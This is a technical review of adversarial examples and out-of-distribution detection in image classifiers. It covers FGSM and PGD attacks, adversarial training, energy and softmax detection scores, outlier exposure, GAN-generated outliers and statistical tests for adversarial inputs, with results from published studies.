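# Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution samples in the hardening of classifiers

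## Classifiers, adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern ones are neural networks. Engineers show the network labelled pictures and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. A network trained this way can be very accurate on new pictures of the same kind and still fail badly on other kinds.

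An attacker can create an adversarial example by altering an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it too. Classifiers can also fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike their training data, without any tampering. For example, a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe will output a digit, often with high confidence, because it has no "none of these" option.

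Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* that researchers often study the two problems separately. The problems share at least part of their cause, though, which raises the question of whether one defence could work for both. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is of the kind the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes or would hardly ever occur in its training data. An outlier is an OOD input used for training or testing.

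### Logits, confidence and energy

For each input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, z₁ to z_K. These are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. With two classes, it equals 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between the larger and the smaller logit. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95.3%. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie.

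That boundary separates the classes but does not enclose any of them. In a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, the gap between logits grows as an input moves away from the boundary, so confidence approaches 100% even in regions that contain no training pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed this out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and showed that deep networks behave similarly. They fed pure noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes.

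Softmax also throws information away. Add 10 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. The energy keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

This is roughly minus the largest logit, so the energy is low when at least one class responds strongly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a sign of whether an input is ID. They derived a simple relation between the two quantities:

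log(softmax confidence) = E(x) + largest logit

ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel in the confidence, which loses some of the signal. Liu and colleagues illustrated this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got nearly the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

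Liu and colleagues also argued that energy tracks how probable an input is, because exp(−E(x)) can be read as an unnormalised probability density. But the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an input's logits can change its energy by any amount without changing its loss. The loss therefore does not force energy to match density, although Liu and colleagues show that training tends to lower the energy of ID inputs. The case for using energy as a score is mostly empirical.

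### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an in-distribution (ID) input changed slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong class. A perturbation budget ε (epsilon) usually limits the change, setting the most that any one pixel can be altered. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated this budget by the precision of digital images, arguing that a classifier should ignore differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range because an 8-bit image discards them. Experiments often use larger budgets. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack of the same name, instead defines a classifier's robustness at a given image as the size of the smallest change that alters its label, which is the distance to the decision boundary.

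The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a measure of how badly a network with parameters θ fits the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel, which direction makes the fit worse. FGSM moves every pixel in that direction by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

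Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice attackers also clip pixel values to the valid range.

Adversarial training uses such attacks as a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

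minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expression ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. At each training step, the algorithm runs PGD on the current images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels.

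If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. PGD only approximates that maximum, so good results against it are evidence of robustness but not proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

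On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.3, FGSM cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues trained against 40-step PGD and got 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack. CIFAR-10 was much harder. With a budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images, while the same wide network could reach 95.2% with ordinary training. Under 20-step PGD, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%, so it still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Networks trained only on FGSM examples with large budgets overfitted to that single-step attack and had no resistance to PGD.

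### Out-of-distribution inputs and detection scores

Whether an input counts as OOD depends on the definition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. Most work on OOD detection uses "OOD" to mean semantic shift. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, because it still shows a dog. Botschen and colleagues instead use density, counting an input as OOD if its probability under the training distribution falls below some small threshold.

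Both definitions exclude a shoe shown to a digit classifier. They can differ on an adversarially altered digit, which is still a digit but may carry a pattern of pixel changes that ordinary data would almost never contain. The vocabulary of neighbouring fields does not help. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers use several of the names in its title interchangeably, even though the set-ups differ.

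OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect, with near-OOD inputs looking similar to the training data and far-OOD inputs looking plainly different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, which has other classes but comes from the same source, and far-OOD images from sets of digits, textures and scenes. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as differing in appearance as well. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes in its usual version, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The far-OOD sets for ImageNet are therefore, by definition, the ones those detectors found easier.

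A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the softmax confidence, now known as the maximum softmax probability, as the score. Detectors based on this score or on energy are post-hoc, meaning that engineers can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. Outlier exposure instead trains the classifier on outliers and penalizes confident predictions on them.

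Two metrics dominate the results:

- AUROC is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. Chance is 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.
- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better.

AUROC depends only on ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC was 90% because real digits usually scored higher. A high AUROC can also hide a high error rate. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 90.9% but an FPR95 of 51.0%, so about half the outliers got through. Energy raised the AUROC only slightly, to 91.9%, but cut FPR95 to 33.0%. When the outliers were house numbers, energy had a worse AUROC than softmax confidence but a better FPR95.

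Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so readers need to check this before comparing results. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their version measures the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

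Energy has a smaller and less consistent advantage over softmax confidence in Zhang and colleagues' larger comparison. On ImageNet with a thousand classes, using energy instead of softmax confidence raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 89.5%, but near-OOD AUROC was about 76% with both. Far-OOD images are not always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD images and 77.8% on far-OOD ones.

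Networks are still overconfident on unfamiliar classes, despite the many new scores proposed for detecting them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a post-hoc detector that uses the curvature of the energy function. The detector improved on earlier methods by an average of 1.63% in AUROC and 2.30% in FPR95.

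### One mechanism behind both failures

Even a small linear classifier can have adversarial examples and confidently accept an outlier. The classifier in this example sorts images of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, into two classes, A and B. For every pixel, the weight for A minus the weight for B is either +0.1 or −0.1. An in-distribution image of class A has a logit gap (A minus B) of 3, so the classifier assigns A a probability of 95.3%.

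The attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. Lowering the pixels with a positive weight difference and raising those with a negative one reduces the gap by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per pixel. Over 784 pixels, the total reduction is 7.84, so the gap falls from 3 to −4.84, and the classifier now assigns a probability of 99.2% to the wrong class, B.

The classifier gives an outlier with a gap of 0 a confidence of 50%, the lowest possible with two classes, so a detector with any reasonable threshold rejects it. The same step, aimed at either class, moves the gap by 7.84 and raises the confidence to 99.96%, which makes the outlier look more like an ID input than the genuine image did.

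Switching to energy does not help in this case. If the weights for A and B are exact opposites and there are no constant terms, the logits are plus and minus half the gap, and the energies follow:

| Input | Gap (A minus B) | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image, clean | 3 | 95.3% for A | −1.55 |
| ID image, perturbed | −4.84 | 99.2% for B | −2.43 |
| Outlier, clean | 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
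| Outlier, perturbed | 7.84 | 99.96% for A | −3.92 |

Lower energy is supposed to mean "more ID-like", and both perturbed inputs have lower energy than the clean ID image.

The attack depends on the direction of each pixel's change. If the attacker moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the 784 contributions would mostly cancel, and the gap would typically shift by about 0.28. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect in training, where an MNIST network trained with random noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, against 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples. The attack's total shift is the budget times the average weight size times the number of pixels, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the output.

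The example leaves out clipping, which keeps pixel values within the valid range. If every pixel were fully black or white and half the changes pointed outside that range, clipping would reduce the shift to 3.92. The gap would be −0.92, and the wrong class would still get a probability of 71.5%.

The account is exact for real linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but the outlier half of the example also applies to them. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues took random noise and added a single gradient step towards a chosen class. The network classified the result as that class 75.3% of the time on average, though only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. Similarly, Botschen and colleagues moved synthetic outliers one signed gradient step towards lower energy. Their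 energies shifted towards those of in-distribution images, even though the outliers did not come to look like those images.

It is less clear how far the linear picture explains deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as one linear function in each small region of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues' account suggests that an image and its FGSM version should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they did not, and that the FGSM direction crossed more regions than a random direction did.

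On the other side, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step flips the output of most random convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. For typical inputs with d numbers, the step is only about 1/√d of the input's own length, up to a constant factor. The core of the proof resembles the linear example:

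1. The output at the starting point is at most some constant a in size.
2. The slope there is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the slope changes by at most C/3, so it stays at or above 2C/3.
4. Following the slope over that distance therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, and its sign flips.

The theorem covers untrained networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not settle what happens after training. It also doesn't strictly contradict the 2019 test, because a path can cross many regions while the slope stays roughly the same overall. The safest reading is that small aligned changes do add up in deep networks, but that "the network is linear" is too simple an explanation.

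### What a hardened classifier should do

Combining the two kinds of input with the two conditions gives four cases:

| | Clean | Perturbed within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **ID input** | Accept, and give the correct class | Accept, and keep the correct class (some researchers say reject) |
| **OOD input** | Reject | Reject |

Adversarial robustness concerns perturbed in-distribution (ID) inputs, and ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns clean OOD inputs. Robust OOD detection covers both ID and OOD inputs, whether clean or perturbed. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, defines it as requiring the detector to accept an input if the original was ID and reject it otherwise, for every change within the perturbation budget, including no change.

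An attacker can violate this requirement in two ways. The attacks in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) push OOD inputs towards high confidence so that the detector accepts them, and push ID inputs towards equal probabilities for all classes so that the detector rejects them. The second attack can require a smaller perturbation. In the linear example, changing each pixel by 0.038 is enough to reduce the ID image's gap from 3 to 0, which gives it the same 50% confidence as the clean outlier.

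Researchers disagree about how to treat inputs in the perturbed ID cell. The picture still shows a member of its class, which is a reason to keep the class, but someone has tampered with it, which is a reason to reject it. Yang and colleagues' survey allows for both views. It lists adversarial examples as covariate shift, under which classifiers normally have to keep working, and lists adversarial defence among the uses of anomaly detection, where the system flags the altered input. A detector that rejects every perturbed digit succeeds by the anomaly detection standard but fails by the 2024 survey's definition.

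## The first outliers used in training, 2014 to 2018

A classifier can learn to reject OOD inputs by training on suitable outliers. Choosing them is hard because the OOD inputs it will receive in use are unknown and far more varied than its classes. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers tried images optimized to fool the classifier, random noise, images from a generative network and large collections of ordinary photographs.

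### Fooling images and the extra class

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images that people could not recognize but that networks assigned to a class with near-certainty. They used LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, and AlexNet, a larger one for ImageNet. They made the images mainly with an evolutionary algorithm that stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random, and stores the result for every class in which it scores higher than the current image.

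Some of the images were grids of independent pixel values, which looked like television static. For others, an evolved function computed each pixel's colour from its position, which gave symmetrical and repeating patterns. On MNIST, both kinds reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the static reached a median of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it reached 99% for 45 of the thousand classes. The patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

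Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, computed how each pixel affected the probability of a chosen class, and changed the pixels to raise that probability until it reached 99.99%. This resembles PGD without a perturbation budget. The resulting images were again mostly unrecognizable.

Many of the evolved patterns contained a feature typical of their assigned class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues blamed the misclassifications on decision boundaries that separate the classes without enclosing them. They expected generative models to be harder to fool because these also estimate how probable an image is, but no generative model could yet handle ImageNet.

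They then tried the obvious remedy, which was to retrain the network with the fooling images in an extra class of their own. (Other researchers later gave adversarial examples a class in the same way.) On MNIST they began with 6,000 pattern images and added 1,000 new ones in each later round, evolving fresh images against each retrained network. After 14 rounds, about a quarter of the training set consisted of fooling images, yet the method still didn't work:

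| MNIST network | Median confidence on new fooling images |
|---|---|
| 1st (original) | 99.99% |
| 2nd | 97.42% |
| 4th (lowest) | 72.52% |
| 7th | 76.13% |
| 15th (last) | 99.15% |

On ImageNet, by contrast, median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class. Accuracy on the original classes did not suffer. The new class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class, and retraining did not help when fooling images were not overrepresented.

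The researchers suspected that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the retrained network had learned, they showed it 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred on a website using the same kind of pattern-generating function. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had learned to spot the style of the images. The researchers attacked the retrained network only with patterns of this kind, so it is unclear how it would have handled static or images made by gradient ascent.

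### Rubbish-class inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues discussed the same problem in 2014 under an older name, the "rubbish class", meaning inputs that a person would not put in any of the classes. They argued that random noise could fool a network without Nguyen and colleagues' elaborate search. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave some class more than 50% probability on 93.4% of noise images.

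A shallow linear classifier for MNIST made the same error on 59.8% of noise images, so the fault was not limited to deep networks. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space, made no such errors. This fits the linear account of overconfidence. However, radial basis function networks generalize poorly, so they were not a practical replacement.

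Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on noise so that it learned to reject it. Its error on fresh noise fell to zero, with no loss of accuracy on clean images, but a single FGSM step that pushed the noise towards a class could still fool it. The altered noise is an early case of an adversarial outlier, an OOD input changed slightly so that the system accepts it as ID.

### Outliers from a generative network

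Training on fooling images or noise had not taught networks to reject outliers in general. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed that the most useful outliers lie just outside the training data. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide stayed overconfident in areas around the classes. When the 100 outliers came from a central square 40 units wide instead, it was confident only on the classes themselves. Adding more outliers to the larger square would probably have fixed the overconfidence, but the space of possible images is far too large to fill this way.

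Their method has no extra class. It asks the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the existing classes whenever it sees an outlier:

minimize over θ: average over ID pairs (x, y) of [ −log p(y | x) ] + β · average over outliers x′ of [ KL(U ‖ p(· | x′)) ]

The first term is the usual classification loss, and β sets the weight of the second. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the classifier's probabilities p₁ to p_K are from it:

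KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) · (log p₁ + … + log p_K)

With ten classes, the penalty is 0 if every class gets 10%. It is about 3.9 if one class gets 99.1% and the other nine get 0.1% each.

To obtain outliers, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Normally the generator learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues added the uniformity penalty to its loss:

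min over G, max over D: β · average over generated x of [ KL(U ‖ p(· | x)) ] + average over real x of [ log D(x) ] + average over generated x of [ log(1 − D(x)) ]

The last two terms pull the generated images towards the real ones, while the penalty pushes them towards places where the classifier is unsure. The intended compromise is an image at the edge of the data. Training repeats three updates:

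1. The discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones.
2. The generator makes images that look more real to the discriminator and less certain to the classifier.
3. The classifier learns from labelled real images, and learns to give uniform predictions on generated ones.

Lee and colleagues compared this with using a collected dataset as the outliers. The table gives FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, using softmax confidence as the detection score:

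| Test outliers | No training outliers | House numbers as training outliers | GAN images as training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 86.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 86.4% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| Photographs of scenes | 86.0% | 89.5% | 60.9% |

After training on house numbers, the detector recognized house numbers as outliers almost perfectly but did slightly worse on the other two cases. The GAN improved detection in all three, and classification accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4%, but the detector still accepted most of the outliers. Lee and colleagues also tuned their settings separately for each test set, using 1,000 images from it, which a user facing unknown outliers could not do.

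Their experiment in the other direction, which looks more significant in hindsight, used CIFAR-10 photographs as training outliers for a house-number classifier. This brought FPR95 to 0.1% or less on every test set, while using the GAN instead gave about 1% on two of them and 9.9% on the third. Collected outliers could therefore work very well if they were varied enough, and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles are more varied than house numbers.

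Lee and colleagues also compared adding an extra class for outliers with training the classifier to make uniform predictions on them, using house numbers as the training outliers. The extra class caught 99.6% of house numbers but none of the shrunken ImageNet photographs or scenes. Uniform predictions caught only about 10% of the photographs and scenes. Lee and colleagues attributed the difference to the extra class overfitting to the training outliers.

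In their GAN, the generator and the classifier are both trained to lower the same penalty, so the generator produces images on which the classifier is already uncertain. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) instead trains the generator to find outliers on which the classifier is confident, which is closer to how an attacker would search. The classifier is then trained to be uncertain about these outliers.

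### Gaps around the data

The GAN method needs outliers that surround the training data, but Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that it does not produce them. Lee and colleagues had shown generated points lining the edge of a simple two-dimensional dataset, but the classifier there had already trained on outliers near the data, so it could guide the generator to regions marked in advance. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the classifier and the GAN together from the start, the generated points lay close to the data but left parts of the edge uncovered, even after much tuning. They expected the problem to be worse for images, which have many more dimensions.

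They also doubted that uncertainty near the data would spread outwards, because many networks, like linear classifiers, become more confident far from the data. Pixel values have limits, so this argument does not apply directly to images. But in a two-dimensional test, a classifier trained to be unsure about nearby outliers was still highly confident about many points further out, while one with an extra class rejected them. Both methods worked when the training outliers covered the whole test area. Lee and colleagues had seen uncertainty spread in a similar network, so the outcome may depend on exactly where the outliers lie.

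Vernekar and colleagues therefore preferred the extra class. They suggested that it had done badly for Lee and colleagues because GAN images do not follow the edge of the data. That can't fully explain the result, since the comparison used photographs of house numbers, not GAN images. But those photographs do not surround CIFAR-10 either, so the broader point about coverage could still be right.

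Later that year, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), made outliers by perturbing training images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers (eight for MNIST) and reconstructs it. The images it can produce form a thin surface in the space of all images. From each training image x, they stepped off that surface:

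x̃ = x + s · v

Here v is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface, and s is a random number between 0.1 and 1. They made a second group of outliers on the surface itself, at the edge of the region containing 95% of the training images, and put both groups in an extra class.

With MNIST as the ID data and handwritten letters as the test outliers, Vernekar and colleagues' method had an FPR95 of 1.6%, against 31.0% for the GAN method. With pictures of clothing as the ID data and MNIST digits as the outliers, the rates were 4.1% and 87.4%. The advantage disappeared when the outliers were very similar to the ID data. For a classifier of the digits 0 to 4 tested on 5 to 9, FPR95 was 23.0%, against 21.9% for the GAN method. Vernekar and colleagues tested only small greyscale images.

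The method also conflicts with adversarial training. A step of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes the average pixel by at most 0.036, far less than the budget of 0.3 common for MNIST. Adversarial training would require a digit altered this slightly to keep its label, but this method trains the classifier to reject it.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took the outliers from large existing collections instead of generating them. For a classifier that uses softmax confidence as its detection score, the loss is:

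minimize over θ: average over ID pairs (x, y) of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · average over outliers x′ of [ H(U; p(· | x′)) ]

H is the cross-entropy, −(1/K) · (log p₁ + … + log p_K). It equals Lee and colleagues' KL penalty plus the constant log K, so minimizing one minimizes the other. The choice of outliers and the way of testing them were new.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained already-trained image classifiers further with this loss, in most cases for ten more epochs (passes through the data) with λ = 0.5. For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, they used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset of small pictures from the web. For classifiers of larger photographs, they used ImageNet pictures from about 22,000 classes, excluding the usual thousand. They took the test outliers from other datasets and did not tune any settings on them. They chose λ using artificial outliers such as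 noise and scrambled training images.

In the table, "false alarms" means the share of ID inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers. This is the reverse of the FPR95 used above. Each figure is an average over eight or nine test sets.

| ID data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
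| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The method reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the classification error on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start worked even better, with an error of 4.26% and a false alarm rate of 6.15%. The method also helped text classifiers. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, AUROC for a classifier of newsgroup posts rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

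Training with outliers improved detection much less on near-OOD inputs than it did on average. With CIFAR-10 images as the test outliers, a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. For the scene classifier, tested on 69 kinds of scene it had not trained on, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. The large average gains came partly from easier test sets, which included random noise and computer-drawn blobs.

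Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model of the data's probability could detect outliers, as Nguyen and colleagues had hoped. They trained PixelCNN++, a generative model that assigns a probability to each image, on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%, far below chance, because it usually assigned higher probabilities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Outlier exposure, with a loss adapted to this model, raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

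### Why collected outliers won

Lee and colleagues tried training on collected outliers before outlier exposure. Salehi and colleagues describe another method from 2018, Prior Networks, which uses OOD data in training to teach a classifier when to be uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues added evidence about which collections of outliers work.

The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes scored 78.5% on the area under the precision–recall curve, another detection metric on which 100% is perfect. Thirty outlier classes gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%. Training with 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images worked almost as well as using larger samples. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers, since natural photographs taught the house-number classifier to reject emojis.

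Synthetic outliers did worse. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used the results as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also ran Lee and colleagues' GAN code on CIFAR-10, then continued training the same network with collected outliers:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.1% | 32.3% |
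| With GAN outliers | 89.6% | 37.3% |
| With GAN outliers, then outlier exposure | 97.2% | 11.8% |

This comparison is not quite direct. The last row includes both kinds of training, and Hendrycks and colleagues used the GAN code's default settings with one network for all the test sets, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs for each test set. The untuned setup is closer to real use, where nobody knows the outliers in advance, but it probably understates what a tuned GAN could do. Still, outlier exposure alone had reached 97.8% on a slightly different network, so the GAN stage does not seem to have been necessary.

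Real outliers were also more practical than generated ones. GANs of the type Lee and colleagues used could not reliably generate larger photographs or text, while real images and text were plentiful, and the classifier needed only a short extra round of training on them. The results also weakened the case for concentrating on outliers near the data. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases but made the classifier slightly worse at spotting noise. Hendrycks and colleagues agreed with Lee and colleagues that uniform predictions on outliers worked better than an extra class.

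None of these tests involved an attacker who alters the outliers, and researchers soon tried to address this by perturbing outliers during training. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that the outlier collections used in training may miss important kinds of outlier, match near-OOD inputs poorly and reduce accuracy on ID inputs. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that a classifier may learn how two datasets differ in appearance instead of how their classes differ. Such concerns have helped revive methods that synthesize outliers, including some described in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) that need no outside collection.

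Outlier exposure remains a standard baseline. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested it with 100 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data and 800 others as the training outliers. Its new method had a lower FPR95 than plain outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%), but also a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%).

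## Adversarial examples treated as outliers, 2017 to 2026

Up to 2018, researchers used fooling images, noise and photographs as training outliers, none of which belonged to any of the classifier's classes. An adversarial example does belong to one, but in 2017 several researchers argued that its improbable pattern of pixel changes still makes it an outlier. If they were right, a detector of unusual inputs could catch adversarial examples too, and the classifier would not have to resist them. Attacks designed to evade the detectors soon undermined this hope. In 2019, researchers proposed a rival explanation, that the perturbations consist of patterns found in ordinary data.

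### Statistical tests and the outlier class

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) reasoned that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because a classifier does well on inputs that follow its training distribution and badly on adversarial examples. They expected a statistical test to be able to detect the difference. The argument has a gap, since classifiers also get some ordinary test inputs wrong, but they could check the prediction.

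Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of inputs X₁ and X₂ are:

MMD(X₁, X₂) = max over f of [ average of f over X₁ − average of f over X₂ ]

Here f is any function in a family of smooth functions. If both sets come from the same distribution, no f should have very different averages on them. Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to judge whether a measured value was too large to be due to chance.

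The experiments used three datasets: MNIST digits, Android apps from the DREBIN malware collection, and medical serum samples from the MicroRNA dataset. On all three, the test distinguished batches of 50 FGSM examples from ordinary data in every one of 200 trials. Detecting the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an attack that changes a few well-chosen features instead of all of them, required batches of 100 on MNIST. The test failed to detect an attack on decision trees that altered about one pixel per digit, even in batches of 500.

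The test was not specific to attacks. The MMD between ordinary MNIST samples was 0.105, and FGSM with a budget of 0.275 raised it to 0.603. Blurring the digits, which is not an attack, raised it to 1.021. JSMA examples, which fooled the network, had an MMD of only 0.14.

A test on batches cannot pick out the individual inputs that someone has altered, so Grosse and colleagues also gave the classifier an extra class:

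1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Make adversarial examples from its training inputs.
3. Train a new classifier on two parts ordinary inputs to one part adversarial examples, with all the adversarial examples in a new outlier class.

Nguyen and colleagues had done much the same with fooling images. The results varied by dataset and attack:

| Dataset and model | Attack | Result with the outlier class |
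|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | FGSM, budget 0.3 | 99.9% detected |
| MNIST, neural network | JSMA | 83.8% detected, 16.2% misclassified |
| DREBIN, neural network | FGSM | About 92% misclassified, no better than before |
| DREBIN, neural network | JSMA | Still succeeds, but must change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3 |
| MicroRNA, logistic regression | FGSM, budget 1.0 | 87.2% misclassified, down from 95.7% |
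| MicroRNA, neural network | FGSM, budget 1.0 | 0.7% misclassified |

Accuracy on clean MNIST digits fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Detection did not transfer reliably between attacks. A network whose outlier class contained JSMA examples detected 96.6% of FGSM examples with a budget of 0.275, but one trained on FGSM examples detected only 9.6% of JSMA examples and misclassified the rest. The FGSM-trained network had learned the style of its training examples, as Nguyen and colleagues' retrained network had.

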